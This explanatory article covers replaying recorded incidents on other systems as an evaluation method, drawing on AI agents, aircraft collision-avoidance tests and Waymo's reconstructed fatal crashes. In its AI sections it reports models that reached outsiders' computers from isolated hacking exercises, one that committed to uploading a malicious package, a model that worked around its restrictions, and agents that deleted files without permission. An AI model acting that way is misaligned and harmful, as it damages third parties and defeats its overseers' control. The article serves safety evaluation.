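# Replaying Recorded Incidents on Other AI Systems as an Evaluation Method

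## What does it mean to replay an incident on another system?

Cross-system replay tests an AI system by running it on the stored inputs from an incident in which a different system caused harm or nearly did. The *source system* is the one that was running during the incident, and the *candidate system* is the one the evaluator runs later. The *incident record* consists of the stored inputs, actions, surroundings and outcome. Most of the systems discussed here are language models, which produce text in response to text. Some work as chatbots and others as *agents*, which can also use tools such as a company database or a command line, so their output changes things outside the conversation.

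Replaying an incident on other systems can show whether a failure is peculiar to one system. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had gained access to outsiders' computer systems during hacking exercises that should have had no internet connection. For three of the incidents, it cut the transcript just before a harmful step and had nine models produce the next step. At the point where Claude Mythos 5 had committed to uploading a malicious software package, new runs of Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, the lowest rate of the nine models. Several other models went ahead in a third to a half of their runs, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always held back. On the transcript of an internal research model, however, Opus 5 almost never held back.

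Replay can also compare products on the same material. *DelusionEval* (2026) draws 677 test histories from the chat transcripts of 18 people who reported "delusional spirals" during heavy chatbot use. It then compares newer chatbots' replies with the original chatbot's.

Developers also use old failures to test new releases. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal use of a model that had worked around its restrictions. Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the environments in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards added. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This replay tested the model and its safeguards together. A "system" here means everything an operator deploys, including the instructions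 and tools.

### An example and some notation

In an invented case, a customer named J. Marsh tells an online shop's support agent that a kettle arrived cracked, and asks for a refund. The agent searches the orders for that name and finds two, order 1041 for a £40 kettle and order 1042 for a £90 kettle. It refunds order 1042, which belongs to a different J. Marsh who had not complained, and tells the customer with the cracked kettle that the money is on its way.

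The record of this incident begins with a starting state s₁, which is the shop's database and tools as they stood when the customer wrote. It then lists observations and actions in order, as o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂ and so on. An observation is whatever the agent receives. Here o₁ is the shop's standing instructions and the customer's message, and o₂ is the list of two orders. An action is whatever the agent sends out, so a₁ is the search and a₂ is the refund. The record ends with the outcome y, the misdirected £90.

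The *history* at step t is everything that the agent has received and done by the time it must choose its next action:

hₜ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ)

A *policy* is a rule that gives each possible next action a probability, depending on the history. Write A for the policy of the source system and B for that of the candidate. The recorded action aₜ is then one draw from A(· | hₜ). The environment E takes the current state and an action, and returns the next state and the next observation:

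(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁) = E(sₜ, aₜ)

In the kettle case, an evaluator would give h₂, the history up to the list of two orders, to the candidate and compare B(· | h₂) with A(· | h₂).

Evaluators have to compare B with A's probabilities, because the recorded action may have been a fluke. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the internal research model stopped its attack once it recognised that its target was a real company. When Anthropic reran the same model from that moment, the model backed off in only about 5.5% of runs. Evaluators therefore need a *same-system control*, a rerun of the source system under the replay conditions. p(A, h) is the share of reruns of A from history h that produce the harmful action, and p(B, h) is the same share for the candidate. If A refunds order 1042 in 60 of 100 reruns and B does so in 5 of 100, the difference is 55 percentage points. Comparing B's 5% with the single recorded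 refund would overstate the gap, because it would treat A as certain to make the refund.

A run also differs from its record. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) writes a run as τ, a list of tool names, arguments and results, and the record as R = C(τ), where C stands for whatever the recorder captures. Two runs can match at one level of detail and differ at another. If the shop logged only tool names, refunds of orders 1041 and 1042 would leave identical records.

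Now suppose the candidate, given h₂, refunds neither order and first calls a tool to look up the identity of the person in the chat. That is a sensible precaution, but the source system never made this call, so the log contains no reply to it.

### Open and closed loop

A test is *open loop* if the system's actions do not change its later inputs, and *closed loop* if they do. In an open-loop replay of the kettle case, the evaluator supplies the recorded o₃, a confirmation of the refund, whatever the candidate has done at step 2. That is a nonsensical answer to an identity lookup. In a closed-loop replay, the candidate's action b₂ goes to a working environment, which returns a fresh observation:

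(s′₃, o′₃) = E(s₂, b₂)

Working agents are always in a closed loop, where their actions affect what they observe next. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, points out that an evaluator who swaps in a candidate model midway and keeps the rest of the old log implicitly assumes an open loop, where the candidate's actions don't affect later observations. This assumption becomes less accurate as *divergence* grows, which is the difference between the recorded events and those the candidate would cause.

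Open-loop tests are still useful for testing how a model judges fixed evidence. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) proposes a "mock" replay for agents that trace the causes of faults in computer systems. A new model receives the tool outputs from an old investigation, and a report compares the two models' conclusions at each step and their final verdicts. This tests whether the new model interprets the same evidence in the same way, but not whether it would have looked for that evidence.

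### Four forms of replay

In the least demanding form of replay, rescoring, the evaluator runs no system and scores the recorded output again with a new rule or a better grader. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (2026), which concerns agents for physics research, recommends keeping enough evidence from each run to allow this and to tell a scientific failure from an infrastructure breakdown. After the kettle incident, the shop could search a year of records for refunds that its agent made while two customers matched the name. It would learn how often the source system took that risk, but nothing about the candidate. Rescoring is therefore mainly a way to prepare for cross-system replay by finding the incidents worth replaying and settling what counts as harm.

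*Frozen-prefix replay* tests whether the candidate would take the same step as the recorded system at a given point in the incident. The candidate receives the *prefix*, which is the part of the recording up to that point, and produces one new response per attempt, which the evaluator scores and then discards. For its April 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic collected internal coding sessions in which a model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. It cut each session just before that action and sampled one action from Mythos Preview and one from the older Claude Opus 4.6. Both models were destructive in fewer than half of the cases, even though every prefix had led to a destructive action the first time. Mythos Preview did better, but the size of its lead depended heavily on which model's sessions supplied the prefixes.

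OpenAI uses the same procedure on ordinary conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues write X → Y for a test in which candidate X answers prefixes from the deployment of an earlier model Y. They draw the prefixes at random from production traffic to forecast how common a fault will be after release. An incident replay can't provide this forecast, because someone chose its prefix for the harm that followed. Incident replays can, however, use the paper's same-system control without changes. The researchers had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own deployment and compared the result with its real traffic, which showed how much error came from the replay itself.

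In the kettle case, a frozen-prefix replay would record the identity lookup as a pass. The pass shows that the candidate did not refund the wrong order at the point where the source system did, but the candidate might still have refunded order 1042 after looking up the customer. If it had handled the complaint from the start, it might also have checked the customer's identity before searching, and so never have reached h₂. Anthropic gives the same warning about its own one-step results, which were produced from a context filled with another model's actions.

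*Branching replay* removes the first of these doubts. The evaluator rebuilds the surroundings at a chosen moment and lets the candidate continue from there, facing the results of its own actions. This tests what the candidate would have brought about from that point on. Gonuguntla did this with agents that repair software, on benchmark tasks rather than incidents. For each branch, she started a fresh container (an isolated copy of the computing environment), reran the recorded actions up to the branching point, gave the new model the recorded messages and let it work until it finished or ran out of steps. As a control, the original model continued in a second branch from the same point. The rebuilding reproduced the recorded return codes, which show whether a command succeeded, in 707 of 708 branches.

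Commands in a container are easy to repeat, but a shop's customer database has changed since the incident, so the evaluator has to decide what happens when the candidate calls the identity tool. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), a technical report on recording software for agents, describes a strict rule for replay from stored responses, under which any departure from the recording ends the run with an error. *Firefly* (2026) describes a more forgiving simulator. It returns the stored reply if the new call is identical to an old one, has a language model write a reply if the two differ only in a minor detail, and otherwise returns a tool error. The kettle candidate would get the error, and might then behave differently from a candidate whose lookup had succeeded. Under *DNative-Twin* (2026), the evaluator can reuse a recorded reply, run a read-only copy of the tool, or use a stub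 that gives a fixed result, and has to note each substitution as a possible source of divergence. The read-only copy is the obvious choice for the shop if somebody saved the database as it stood on the day of the incident. The lookup would show that the customer in the chat placed order 1041, and the evaluator could see which order the candidate then refunded.

The most laborious form, *incident reconstruction*, is used when the original inputs were never recorded or are not available. Suppose the only record is a newspaper item about a shop that refunded the wrong customer. An evaluator can build an imitation shop with two customers of the same name and run any number of systems in it, including the source system if it still exists. This tests the broader question of whether these systems cause this kind of harm in this kind of situation. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) treats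 an incident report as a claim about what caused the harm, and builds each environment twice, once with the suspected hazard and once without. In the shop example, the second copy, called a *matched control*, would have only one customer with that name. If wrong refunds are as common there, the shared name did not cause them.

Rebuilt scenarios can give different results from frozen prefixes, even when the same company studies the same models. Anthropic had the transcripts of its incidents, but it also built simulated hacking exercises modelled on them so that it could observe models from the start of a task. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and the newer Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In the frozen-prefix test, Opus 5 had held back every time at the critical step of the Mythos 5 transcript. These results are compatible because a full run offers many occasions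 for harm, while a frozen prefix offers only one, and because an automated auditor in the simulation was actively trying to draw out bad behaviour. Mythos 5 did worse than Opus 5 in both tests, which makes that ranking more credible than either model's percentage.

### Debugging, benchmarks and live trials

Programmers also use the word "replay" for a debugging method. The companion paper to the report on recording software, also titled *NovaFabric* (2026), distinguishes presenting recorded inputs to a live model, whose output may differ from the original, from reconstructing a past run using stored responses. Programmers use the second kind to find a fault in a system, so they keep the system the same, and any difference between the two runs is unwanted. Cross-system replay needs a live candidate, and its differences from the original run are the result. According to *Testing and Evaluation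 of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), even a perfect debugging replay shows only that the recorded configuration is reproducible, not that the whole deployed system is.

An ordinary benchmark consists of tasks that somebody invented or collected in advance. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) tests support agents with 281 imitation tools, whose replies a language model writes to suit each scenario. It uses imitations partly because live tools could change real customers' data. Such a test can cover far more situations than a file of incidents, but its designers have to think of each trap, and people overlook traps like two customers with the same name. Models also recognise such tests. Williams and colleagues report that in the OpenAI study, GPT-5.2, when asked, classified nearly all runs from traditional evaluations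 as tests, but only about 5% of those that began from real conversations.

A live comparison would send half of the shop's new customers to the source system and half to the candidate. It is closed loop, with real people, and nothing has to be rebuilt, but rare events can take a long time to occur. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) notes that a million sampled conversations are unlikely to contain a failure that occurs once in ten million, and the same limit applies to a live trial. The shop might wait months for another pair of customers named J. Marsh, and if the candidate then made the same mistake, the wrong person would again receive the money. A replay puts the candidate in that situation on the first day without moving any money.

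## What do flight recorders and aircraft collision-avoidance tests show?

Aviation investigators have relied on standard recordings for decades, and after some accidents they have tested what another pilot or warning system would have done. An airliner carries two crash-protected recorders. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, airspeed, heading, acceleration, engine speed and the positions of the controls. The cockpit voice recorder stores the crew's speech, their radio traffic and other sounds, including alarms.

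In Annex 6 to the Chicago Convention, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, lists the parameters that flight recorders must record. For each parameter, the list gives a measuring range, the longest interval allowed between samples, an accuracy and a resolution. For instance, recorders must sample vertical acceleration at least eight times a second and altitude at least once a second. US law requires airliners built since August 2002 to record at least 88 parameters.

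With a common list, investigators know which measurements to expect from an unfamiliar aircraft, how often it took them and how large their errors may be. The list also helps them combine a recording with other evidence. In January 2025, a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. For *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) merged flight-recorder and radar data into a best estimate of where both aircraft were at each second. Some gaps remained. For example, the jet's recorder stored the time of a traffic alert but not whether the crew's display had shown the direction of the other aircraft.

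Even a complete flight recording covers only one course of events. To find out what would have happened with a different pilot, investigators have to put one in control of a simulated aircraft that responds to their actions.

### Other pilots on Flight 1549

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320, struck a flock of Canada geese soon after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The captain landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. The recorders captured the crew's actions in detail, although investigators had to infer the position of the engine master switches from a fuel valve. The recordings could not show whether the aircraft could have reached a runway.

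The investigators used Airbus simulators in Toulouse to find out. According to the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), they matched the accident flight's wind, temperature and weight, as well as its flight profile up to the loss of thrust. The simulator pilots chose their own course from that point, so this was a branching replay with people as the candidates.

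Pilots tried to return to an airport in 20 runs that started shortly before the loss of thrust. The investigators discarded five because of poor data or simulator faults. In eight of the remaining 15 (53%), the pilot turned towards an airport immediately and landed successfully. Five of seven attempts at LaGuardia's runway 13 succeeded, as did two of six at its runway 22 and one of two at Teterboro Airport in New Jersey. In one run, the pilot failed to land on runway 13 after waiting 35 seconds to turn back, a delay meant to allow for the time a crew needs to recognise the problem and decide what to do.

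The NTSB itself raised an objection about hindsight to the eight successes. The simulator pilots had received a full briefing on the manoeuvre, so they knew what was about to happen. The real crew spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart the engines because nothing in the cockpit indicated that the engines were too damaged to recover. The two groups therefore had different histories when they made their decisions, even though the simulated aircraft was in the same position as the real one. CBS News pointed out that the captain also could not have known that a return would succeed. He told investigators that turning back would have been "an irrevocable choice", since an aircraft that fell short of the runway would have had nowhere else to land.

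The NTSB concluded that ditching in the river had offered the best chance of survival. The trials support this, but only one run allowed for human reaction time. A series of runs with delays of 5, 10, 15 and 20 seconds would have shown how quickly the chance of reaching a runway disappeared.

Another part of the same trials allowed a fairer comparison with the captain. Pilots started at 1,500 feet and tried to land on the water at a descent angle of 0.5°, the shallow angle Airbus had assumed when it certified the aircraft for ditching. In 11 of 12 usable runs, they touched down at between 1.5° and 3.6°, compared with 3.4° on the accident flight. Only an Airbus test pilot, using a special technique, managed a shallower angle than the target. Since other pilots given the same task did about as well as the captain, the steep touchdown reflects an unrealistic target more than his flying.

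### Two collision-avoidance systems on the same encounters

Software is easier to compare than pilots because an evaluator can run it from the same starting point thousands of times without including the outcome in its input. The closest precedent for cross-system replay is the testing of airborne collision-avoidance systems, which track nearby aircraft and give pilots two kinds of warning. A *traffic alert* warns that another aircraft is close, and a *resolution advisory* gives a maneuver to avoid it, such as climbing at 1,500 feet per minute.

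Airliners have widely carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) since the mid-1990s. Its successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), became an accepted standard in 2018. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains how the two systems choose manoeuvres differently. TCAS projects both aircraft forward in straight lines, works out whether a climb or a descent would leave more vertical space between them, and selects the mildest manoeuvre in that direction that leaves enough space. ACAS X uses a table of penalties that its designers computed in advance by working backwards from possible collisions. The table allows for random movements by the other aircraft and for pilots who respond late. It assigns a large penalty to a collision and a small one to an unnecessary advisory, and the system picks the manoeuvre with the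 lowest expected penalty.

Real near-collisions are too rare to test such systems thoroughly, so engineers generate artificial ones from an *encounter model*, a statistical description of how aircraft behave when they come close to each other. For the models behind ACAS X, they extracted variables from encounters found in nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. They then fitted a single probability distribution to all the variables, which preserves the links between them, such as the tendency of aircraft at higher altitudes to fly faster. The result is usually a pair of Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of each variable depends on others. One network generates the starting situation, and the other generates the changes from each moment to the next.

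An engineer can draw any number of encounters from such a model and run both systems on them. These encounters never took place, so this is not a replay of recorded incidents. The method loses the details of particular events but provides millions of cases whose relative frequency is known.

The usual measure of failure is a *near mid-air collision*, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories*, give the standard formula for comparing a system with having no system at all:

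risk ratio = Σᵢ wᵢ P(N | system, i) / Σᵢ wᵢ P(N | no system, i)

Here i indexes the encounters, N is a near mid-air collision, and wᵢ is the weight that the encounter model assigns to encounter i. ICAO's targets are a ratio of at most 0.18 (a risk reduction of at least 82%) when the other aircraft has no collision-avoidance system, and at most 0.04 when it has one.

ACAS X performed better than TCAS in direct comparisons. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) cites results from nearly six million encounters drawn from the radar-based model. The probability of a near mid-air collision was 2.18 in 10,000 with TCAS and 1.74 in 10,000 with ACAS X, a reduction of about 20%. Across three sets of encounters, the reduction ranged from 17% to 54%. It was largest in the set with by far the most dangerous encounters, so the size of the advantage depends on which encounters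 the evaluator chooses. On another set, ACAS X also gave about half as many alerts.

A collision-avoidance system that does better on average can still do worse in some encounters, and Lee and colleagues looked for these. They ran two copies of a simulator that were identical except for the collision-avoidance system. Both copies used the same random seeds, the numbers that determine a simulator's chance events, so the simulated pilots made the same unprompted turns and climbs until the systems gave different advice and the flight paths separated. After that, each copy generated further events based on its own situation. An algorithm searched for seeds that led to a near mid-air collision with one system but not the other, favoring more probable sequences of events.

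The researchers searched 2,700 starting encounters for failures of ACAS X alone and 2,700 for failures of TCAS alone, keeping the ten best sequences from each start. They found 28 near mid-air collisions with ACAS X, from 10 starting encounters, and 39 with TCAS, from 22 starting encounters. The study reports this difference as 39.3% more near mid-air collisions with TCAS. The algorithm searched specifically for failures, and sequences from the same start are often variations on one situation, so this figure is not an accident rate. The large random samples are better evidence of which system is safer.

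The search is more useful for showing how each system fails. In one encounter, two aircraft approached almost head-on at the same height, and TCAS issued its advisories just as they crossed in altitude. Following the advisories brought the aircraft closer together. TCAS then reversed them, but the aircraft crossed again before the pilots responded, and a third time as they came together. ACAS X resolved the encounter by advising slightly earlier and not changing its advice. However, ACAS X generally alerts later than TCAS to avoid needless alarms, and this led to failures when aircraft were climbing or descending fast. An investigator who had only one of those 28 sequences would have concluded that TCAS was safer.

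### The Washington collision

The investigation of the 2025 collision included a true cross-system replay. The jet carried a version of TCAS, which gave its crew a traffic alert 19 seconds before impact. It gave no resolution advisory, because TCAS suppresses these below 900 feet during a descent to avoid nuisance alarms near airports. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory, which had helped develop ACAS X, reran the encounter with different equipment. It ran each condition at least 100 times, varying the errors in the surveillance data. The simulated pilots ignored traffic alerts but obeyed every resolution advisory, responding after five seconds, or three for a follow-up.

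The NTSB reports these results, in which ACAS Xa is the version for airliners and ACAS Xr is an unfinished version for helicopters:

| Equipment in the simulation | Result |
|---|---|
| TCAS with its existing altitude limit | No resolution advisory |
| TCAS with advisories allowed down to 300 feet | Risk of a near mid-air collision more than 65% lower |
| ACAS Xa with its existing altitude limit | Traffic alert about 8 seconds earlier, but no resolution advisory |
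| ACAS Xa with advisories allowed down to 300 feet | Risk more than 90% lower |
| ACAS Xr on the helicopter, unmodified TCAS on the jet | Risk more than 50% lower |

The run with unmodified TCAS is the same-system control. The laboratory also changed the altitude limit separately from the software, so it could tell their effects apart. Comparing only TCAS with ACAS Xa would have suggested that the new software was of little use here, when the inherited altitude limit was limiting its performance. The same error could occur with AI agents if a candidate model runs under the source system's instructions.

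The replay measured only how much a lower limit would have helped in this one accident. It could not measure how many false alarms the change would cause on ordinary landings, so the NTSB asked the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, to study whether the change would be feasible.

The investigators also ran an open-loop test. The helicopter crew had tablets with an app that displays nearby traffic, so the investigators fed the recorded positions into a simulation of the app. The simulation showed that the tablets could have displayed a warning 48 seconds before the collision. But the crew's helmets received no sound from the tablets, and other Army pilots said they did not watch their tablets during demanding low-level flight. The NTSB judged it unlikely that the crew was using the tablets to look for traffic. A simulated warning is therefore weak evidence that the crew would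 have avoided the collision, unless the evaluator also has a realistic account of how people respond to such a warning.

### Why the comparison works for aircraft

Collision avoidance needs very little input. In Lee and colleagues' simulator, each system received its own aircraft's vertical speed, altitude, heading and height above the ground, along with the distance, direction and relative altitude of each nearby aircraft. It then output one of ten basic advisories. Although TCAS and ACAS X work on different principles internally, they had identical input and output formats, so the researchers could swap one for the other without translating anything.

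The simulated encounters were also short, at most 50 steps of about a second each, so divergence had little time to grow. When it did grow, the simulator could calculate the new positions from simple equations of motion. A support agent's conversation can continue for hours, and there are no such equations for calculating a customer's next message.

The remaining unknown is how the pilot will respond, which the simulations model with explicit rules. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, pilots followed every resolution advisory perfectly after a fixed delay, but real pilots do not always do so. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that conflicted with TCAS. A simulation in which every pilot obeys TCAS would never produce that accident. The review by Katz and colleagues estimates that TCAS cuts collision risk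 by a factor of about 62 when both aircraft carry it, but only if both crews respond to their advisories.

Developers can check these assumptions against real flights. While developing ACAS Xa, they flew 279 scripted encounters and used the results to correct and validate the simulation tools. They then flew the system in ordinary operations across the United States for nine months and found that its traffic alerts needed changes. The assumptions about pilots are still simplified, but anyone who doubts them can change the delay or the rate of compliance and rerun the comparison.

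### Recorders in cars and robots

Regulators and researchers have applied the idea of the flight recorder to other machines, but mostly to establish what happened or who was responsible. Many cars have an *event data recorder*, which saves a few seconds of data around a crash. The US standard, Part 563 of the federal vehicle safety rules, originally called for five seconds of pre-crash data, including speed, accelerator position and whether the driver was braking. A rule issued in December 2024 extends this to 20 seconds and raises the sampling rate from two to ten times a second.

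A car's recorder doesn't store enough information to rerun a crash with another driver or driving system. If a car hits a pedestrian, the recorder may show that the driver braked one second before the impact. It doesn't show where the pedestrian was, when they became visible or what other traffic was nearby. The driving system being tested needs this information to decide whether to brake. Investigators would have to get it from video, witnesses or marks on the road, and then build a simulation of the crash.

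UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, requires a separate store of data for automated driving. This store logs events such as the system switching on or off, a demand that the driver take over, an emergency manoeuvre, a detected collision or a serious failure. Each entry has a date and a time to the nearest second, and investigators must be able to identify the software version that was running.

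The log is designed to show whether the person or the car was driving, which identifies the source system for a replay. An evaluator can use the recorded software version to choose the program for the same-system control. But the required entries include no camera images or radar readings, so neither the original program nor a candidate could be run through the event from this log alone.

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argue that robots and autonomous systems should continuously record their sensor data and relevant internal states, so that investigators can determine how and why a robot caused an accident. Such a recorder could support a frozen-prefix replay because it would store the observations that the car recorders lack. An evaluator could give a candidate the robot's camera images from the last few seconds before the accident and see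 whether the candidate would have stopped.

This works only if the recorder keeps enough of the raw data. Suppose a care robot runs into someone's foot after its software classified the foot as a shadow. If the recorder kept only the label "shadow", every candidate would start from the same mistake. A candidate could classify the foot itself if the recorder kept the image, provided that the candidate accepts images from that kind of camera. Even then, if the candidate steered left instead of following the recorded path, the evaluator would need a model of the room to supply its next camera images.

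## How are recorded road crashes rerun with a different driver?

A car's recorder stores little about the car's surroundings, so researchers who want to rerun a road crash with a different driver begin with an incident reconstruction. They then run a branching replay in a simulator, with driving software as the candidate in place of the human driver.

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, rebuilt fatal crashes from Chandler, a city near Phoenix, Arizona, in simulation and replaced the human drivers with its software, the Waymo Driver. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure in detail.

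### From the police file to the simulator

The researchers first asked the police and two state departments for the file on every fatal crash in Chandler from 2008 to 2017. A file could include police reports, scene diagrams, photographs, witness statements, surveillance footage and data from a car's event data recorder. Some files held much more than others.

An outside engineering firm then turned each file into a single account of the road users' movements before the impact, the size of the vehicles and the timing of any traffic lights. The firm's staff did not know that Waymo would use their work, or why, so they could not bias uncertain measurements in the software's favour.

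A simulator needs the road and the events in a format it can read. ASAM, a standards body for the car industry, publishes a format for each. OpenDRIVE describes the road, including its lanes, curves and junctions. OpenSCENARIO describes what the road users do, including their starting positions, their manoeuvres and the triggers for those manoeuvres, such as a car starting its left turn when a van is 30 m from the junction. An evaluator can load a crash in these formats into different simulators. Waymo loaded the reconstructed paths directly into its own simulator, on a three-dimensional map that one of its test cars had recorded. The map included the trees, poles and buildings that might block a sensor's view.

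A replacement driver can avoid a recorded crash simply by arriving at a different time. Suppose the original driver was going 20 mph over the speed limit when another car pulled out. The Waymo Driver keeps to the limit, so if it started from the same place at the same moment, it would reach the junction late and miss the other car. The simulation would count this as a crash avoided, although the software had not reacted to anything. To prevent this, the researchers calculated where the two paths would cross if neither driver reacted, then shifted the Waymo Driver's start so that it would reach that point at the same time as the other vehicle. They also started it far enough back that the other vehicle was out of sensor range, so that the Waymo Driver could approach as it normally would.

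As a result, unlike a language model continuing another model's transcript, the candidate never inherits the original driver's behaviour. But the event is now the nearest equivalent that a law-abiding car could meet, rather than exactly the one in the police file.

During each run, the software received its input from simulated sensors with realistic range, field of view and delay. The other road user kept to its path without trying to avoid the crash, even if the real person had braked. Parts of the software and the simulator vary slightly from run to run, so the researchers ran each case five times and kept the worst result. When nobody knew exactly when a light had turned amber, they tried the possible moments in half-second steps and again kept the worst result.

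The last step was to score each run. If the vehicles touched, the researchers calculated how abruptly the impact changed each vehicle's velocity and which direction the force came from. Statistical models fitted to US crash data converted these figures into a probability of serious injury. For pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the models used the speed at impact instead. The researchers then classified the crash in each run as avoided, mitigated (made less severe), unchanged or worse.

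### A braking example

Simple arithmetic shows how much can depend on the reconstruction. A car travels at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at distance d. Its driver reacts after a time r and then brakes with constant deceleration a. The distance the car needs to stop is

D = vr + v²/(2a)

If D is greater than d and the driver starts braking before reaching the obstacle, the car hits it at a speed of

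u = √(v² − 2a(d − vr))

For example, a car might be travelling at v = 20 m/s (about 45 mph) with d = 40 m in which to stop and a braking deceleration of a = 8 m/s². A driver who reacts after 1.5 seconds covers 30 m before braking, and braking over the last 10 m only reduces the speed to about 15.5 m/s. A driver who reacts after 0.5 seconds covers 10 m before braking and another 25 m while braking, stopping with 5 m to spare. If the slower driver was in the real crash and the faster one is the candidate, the replay shows that the candidate would have prevented it.

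Suppose the obstacle was really 34 m away, so the reconstruction was off by 6 m. The driver who reacts faster would then have hit it at 4 m/s. If the obstacle was more than 55 m away, the driver who reacts more slowly would have stopped too. The difference in reaction time decides whether there is a collision only if the true distance was between 35 and 55 m.

An error in the speed can have the same effect. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) estimates speeds from video by counting the frames a car takes to pass between two reference points. At 25 frames per second, a car that covers 8 m in ten frames is travelling at 20 m/s. If the true count was nine frames, it was travelling at 22.2 m/s. The faster driver would then have needed 42 m to stop and would have hit the obstacle at about 5.6 m/s, so a miscount of one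 frame would have reversed the verdict.

Evaluators can deal with uncertain measurements by simulating a range of possible crashes instead of one. If the evidence fits any distance from 34 to 46 m equally well, the faster driver stops in 11 cases out of 12 and the slower driver in none. The drivers still clearly differ, and the range shows how much the result depends on the measurement. Waymo used a single reconstruction for each crash. Scanlon and colleagues warn that both the police data and variability in the software could change individual results.

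### The Chandler crashes

The researchers identified 107 fatal crashes and received usable files for 92. They dropped one because the road had changed too much. The remaining 91 crashes involved 166 road users in the first impact, but the Waymo Driver could not replace all of them. The researchers excluded 56, mostly motorcyclists and pedestrians, and another 19 because the car would have been on a road that Waymo had not mapped or that had a speed limit above 45 mph. This left 91 drivers in 72 crashes.

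They sorted these drivers into two roles. An *initiator* made the first unexpected move, such as running a red light, and a *responder* had to react to it. The Waymo Driver replaced 52 initiators and 39 responders, one at a time.

The Waymo Driver avoided the crash in all 52 initiator runs without braking or swerving hard. In the red-light cases, the researchers timed the approach as though the light were green, then ran the simulation with the real red light, and the Waymo Driver stopped. Where a human had drifted off the road, it stayed in its lane. These runs show that the software does not make the mistakes these particular people made, but they can't measure how often it makes mistakes of its own, because every crash in the set began with a human error.

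The responder runs are a harder test, because the dangerous situation arises whatever the software does. The Waymo Driver avoided 32 of the 39 crashes (82%), made four less severe, and made none worse.

| Type of crash | Responder runs | Avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At an intersection | 21 | 17 | 4 | 0 |
| With a pedestrian | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
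| Head-on | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Struck from behind | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In the three unchanged cases, another vehicle ran into the back of the car while it was stationary, pulling away from a light or driving at a steady speed, and there was little any driver could have done. In the four less severe crashes, somebody turned left across the Waymo Driver's path at the last moment. The software cut the speed at impact by between 19% and 66%. The largest reduction, from 39 to 13 mph, lowered the estimated risk of serious injury from 11% to 0.7%. The smallest, from 43 to 35 mph, lowered it from 48% to 37%.

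The Waymo Driver did not need an emergency manoeuvre in 20 of the 32 successful responder runs. Waymo's *Replaying real life*, a blog post about the study, describes one crash in which a speeding driver ran a red light. When the Waymo Driver replaced the speeding driver, it kept to the speed limit and stopped at the light. When it replaced the responder, it had a green light but predicted that the approaching car would not stop, so it slowed down until the car had passed.

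### An attentive driver for comparison

The 82% figure is hard to interpret because the set contains only crashes, so the human drivers scored zero by construction. According to the police, many of the people involved were impaired, and others may have been tired or distracted. A sober, attentive driver might also have avoided most of these crashes.

Investigators of the Washington collision could rerun the original warning system as a control, but researchers can't rerun a human driver, such as one who died in Chandler in 2012. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2022) instead used a *reference driver*, a model of a person who is unimpaired and always watching the danger. No real person drives so consistently, so the model sets a higher standard than the average motorist would.

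The braking example shows why the reference driver's reaction time matters. The same software could look good compared with a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and bad compared with one who takes 0.5 seconds. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, uses fixed reaction times in its performance requirements. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* argues that conventional estimates make people seem too slow in sudden emergencies and too quick in ones that develop gradually. Waymo's model measures reaction time from the moment events first contradict what the driver expected, and the driver reacts sooner if the evidence of danger builds up quickly. The company fitted the model to recordings of real crashes and near-crashes. After reacting, the reference driver brakes at up to 8.3 m/s² and can also swerve.

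The researchers left out the three cases in which the car was struck from behind, which leaves 36 responder crashes. The Waymo Driver had avoided 20 of these through early, gentle adjustments. The other 16 required emergency action, and in these the researchers let the reference driver take over:

| In the 16 emergencies | Waymo Driver | Reference driver |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes avoided | 12 (75%) | 10 (62.5%) |
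| Crashes made less severe | 4 | 5 |
| Crashes not made less severe | 0 | 1 |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |

The last row adds up the risk across the crashes, so the most dangerous ones count for most. If pᵢ is the highest probability of serious injury to anyone in crash i, then

reduction = 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ(simulated) / Σᵢ pᵢ(original)

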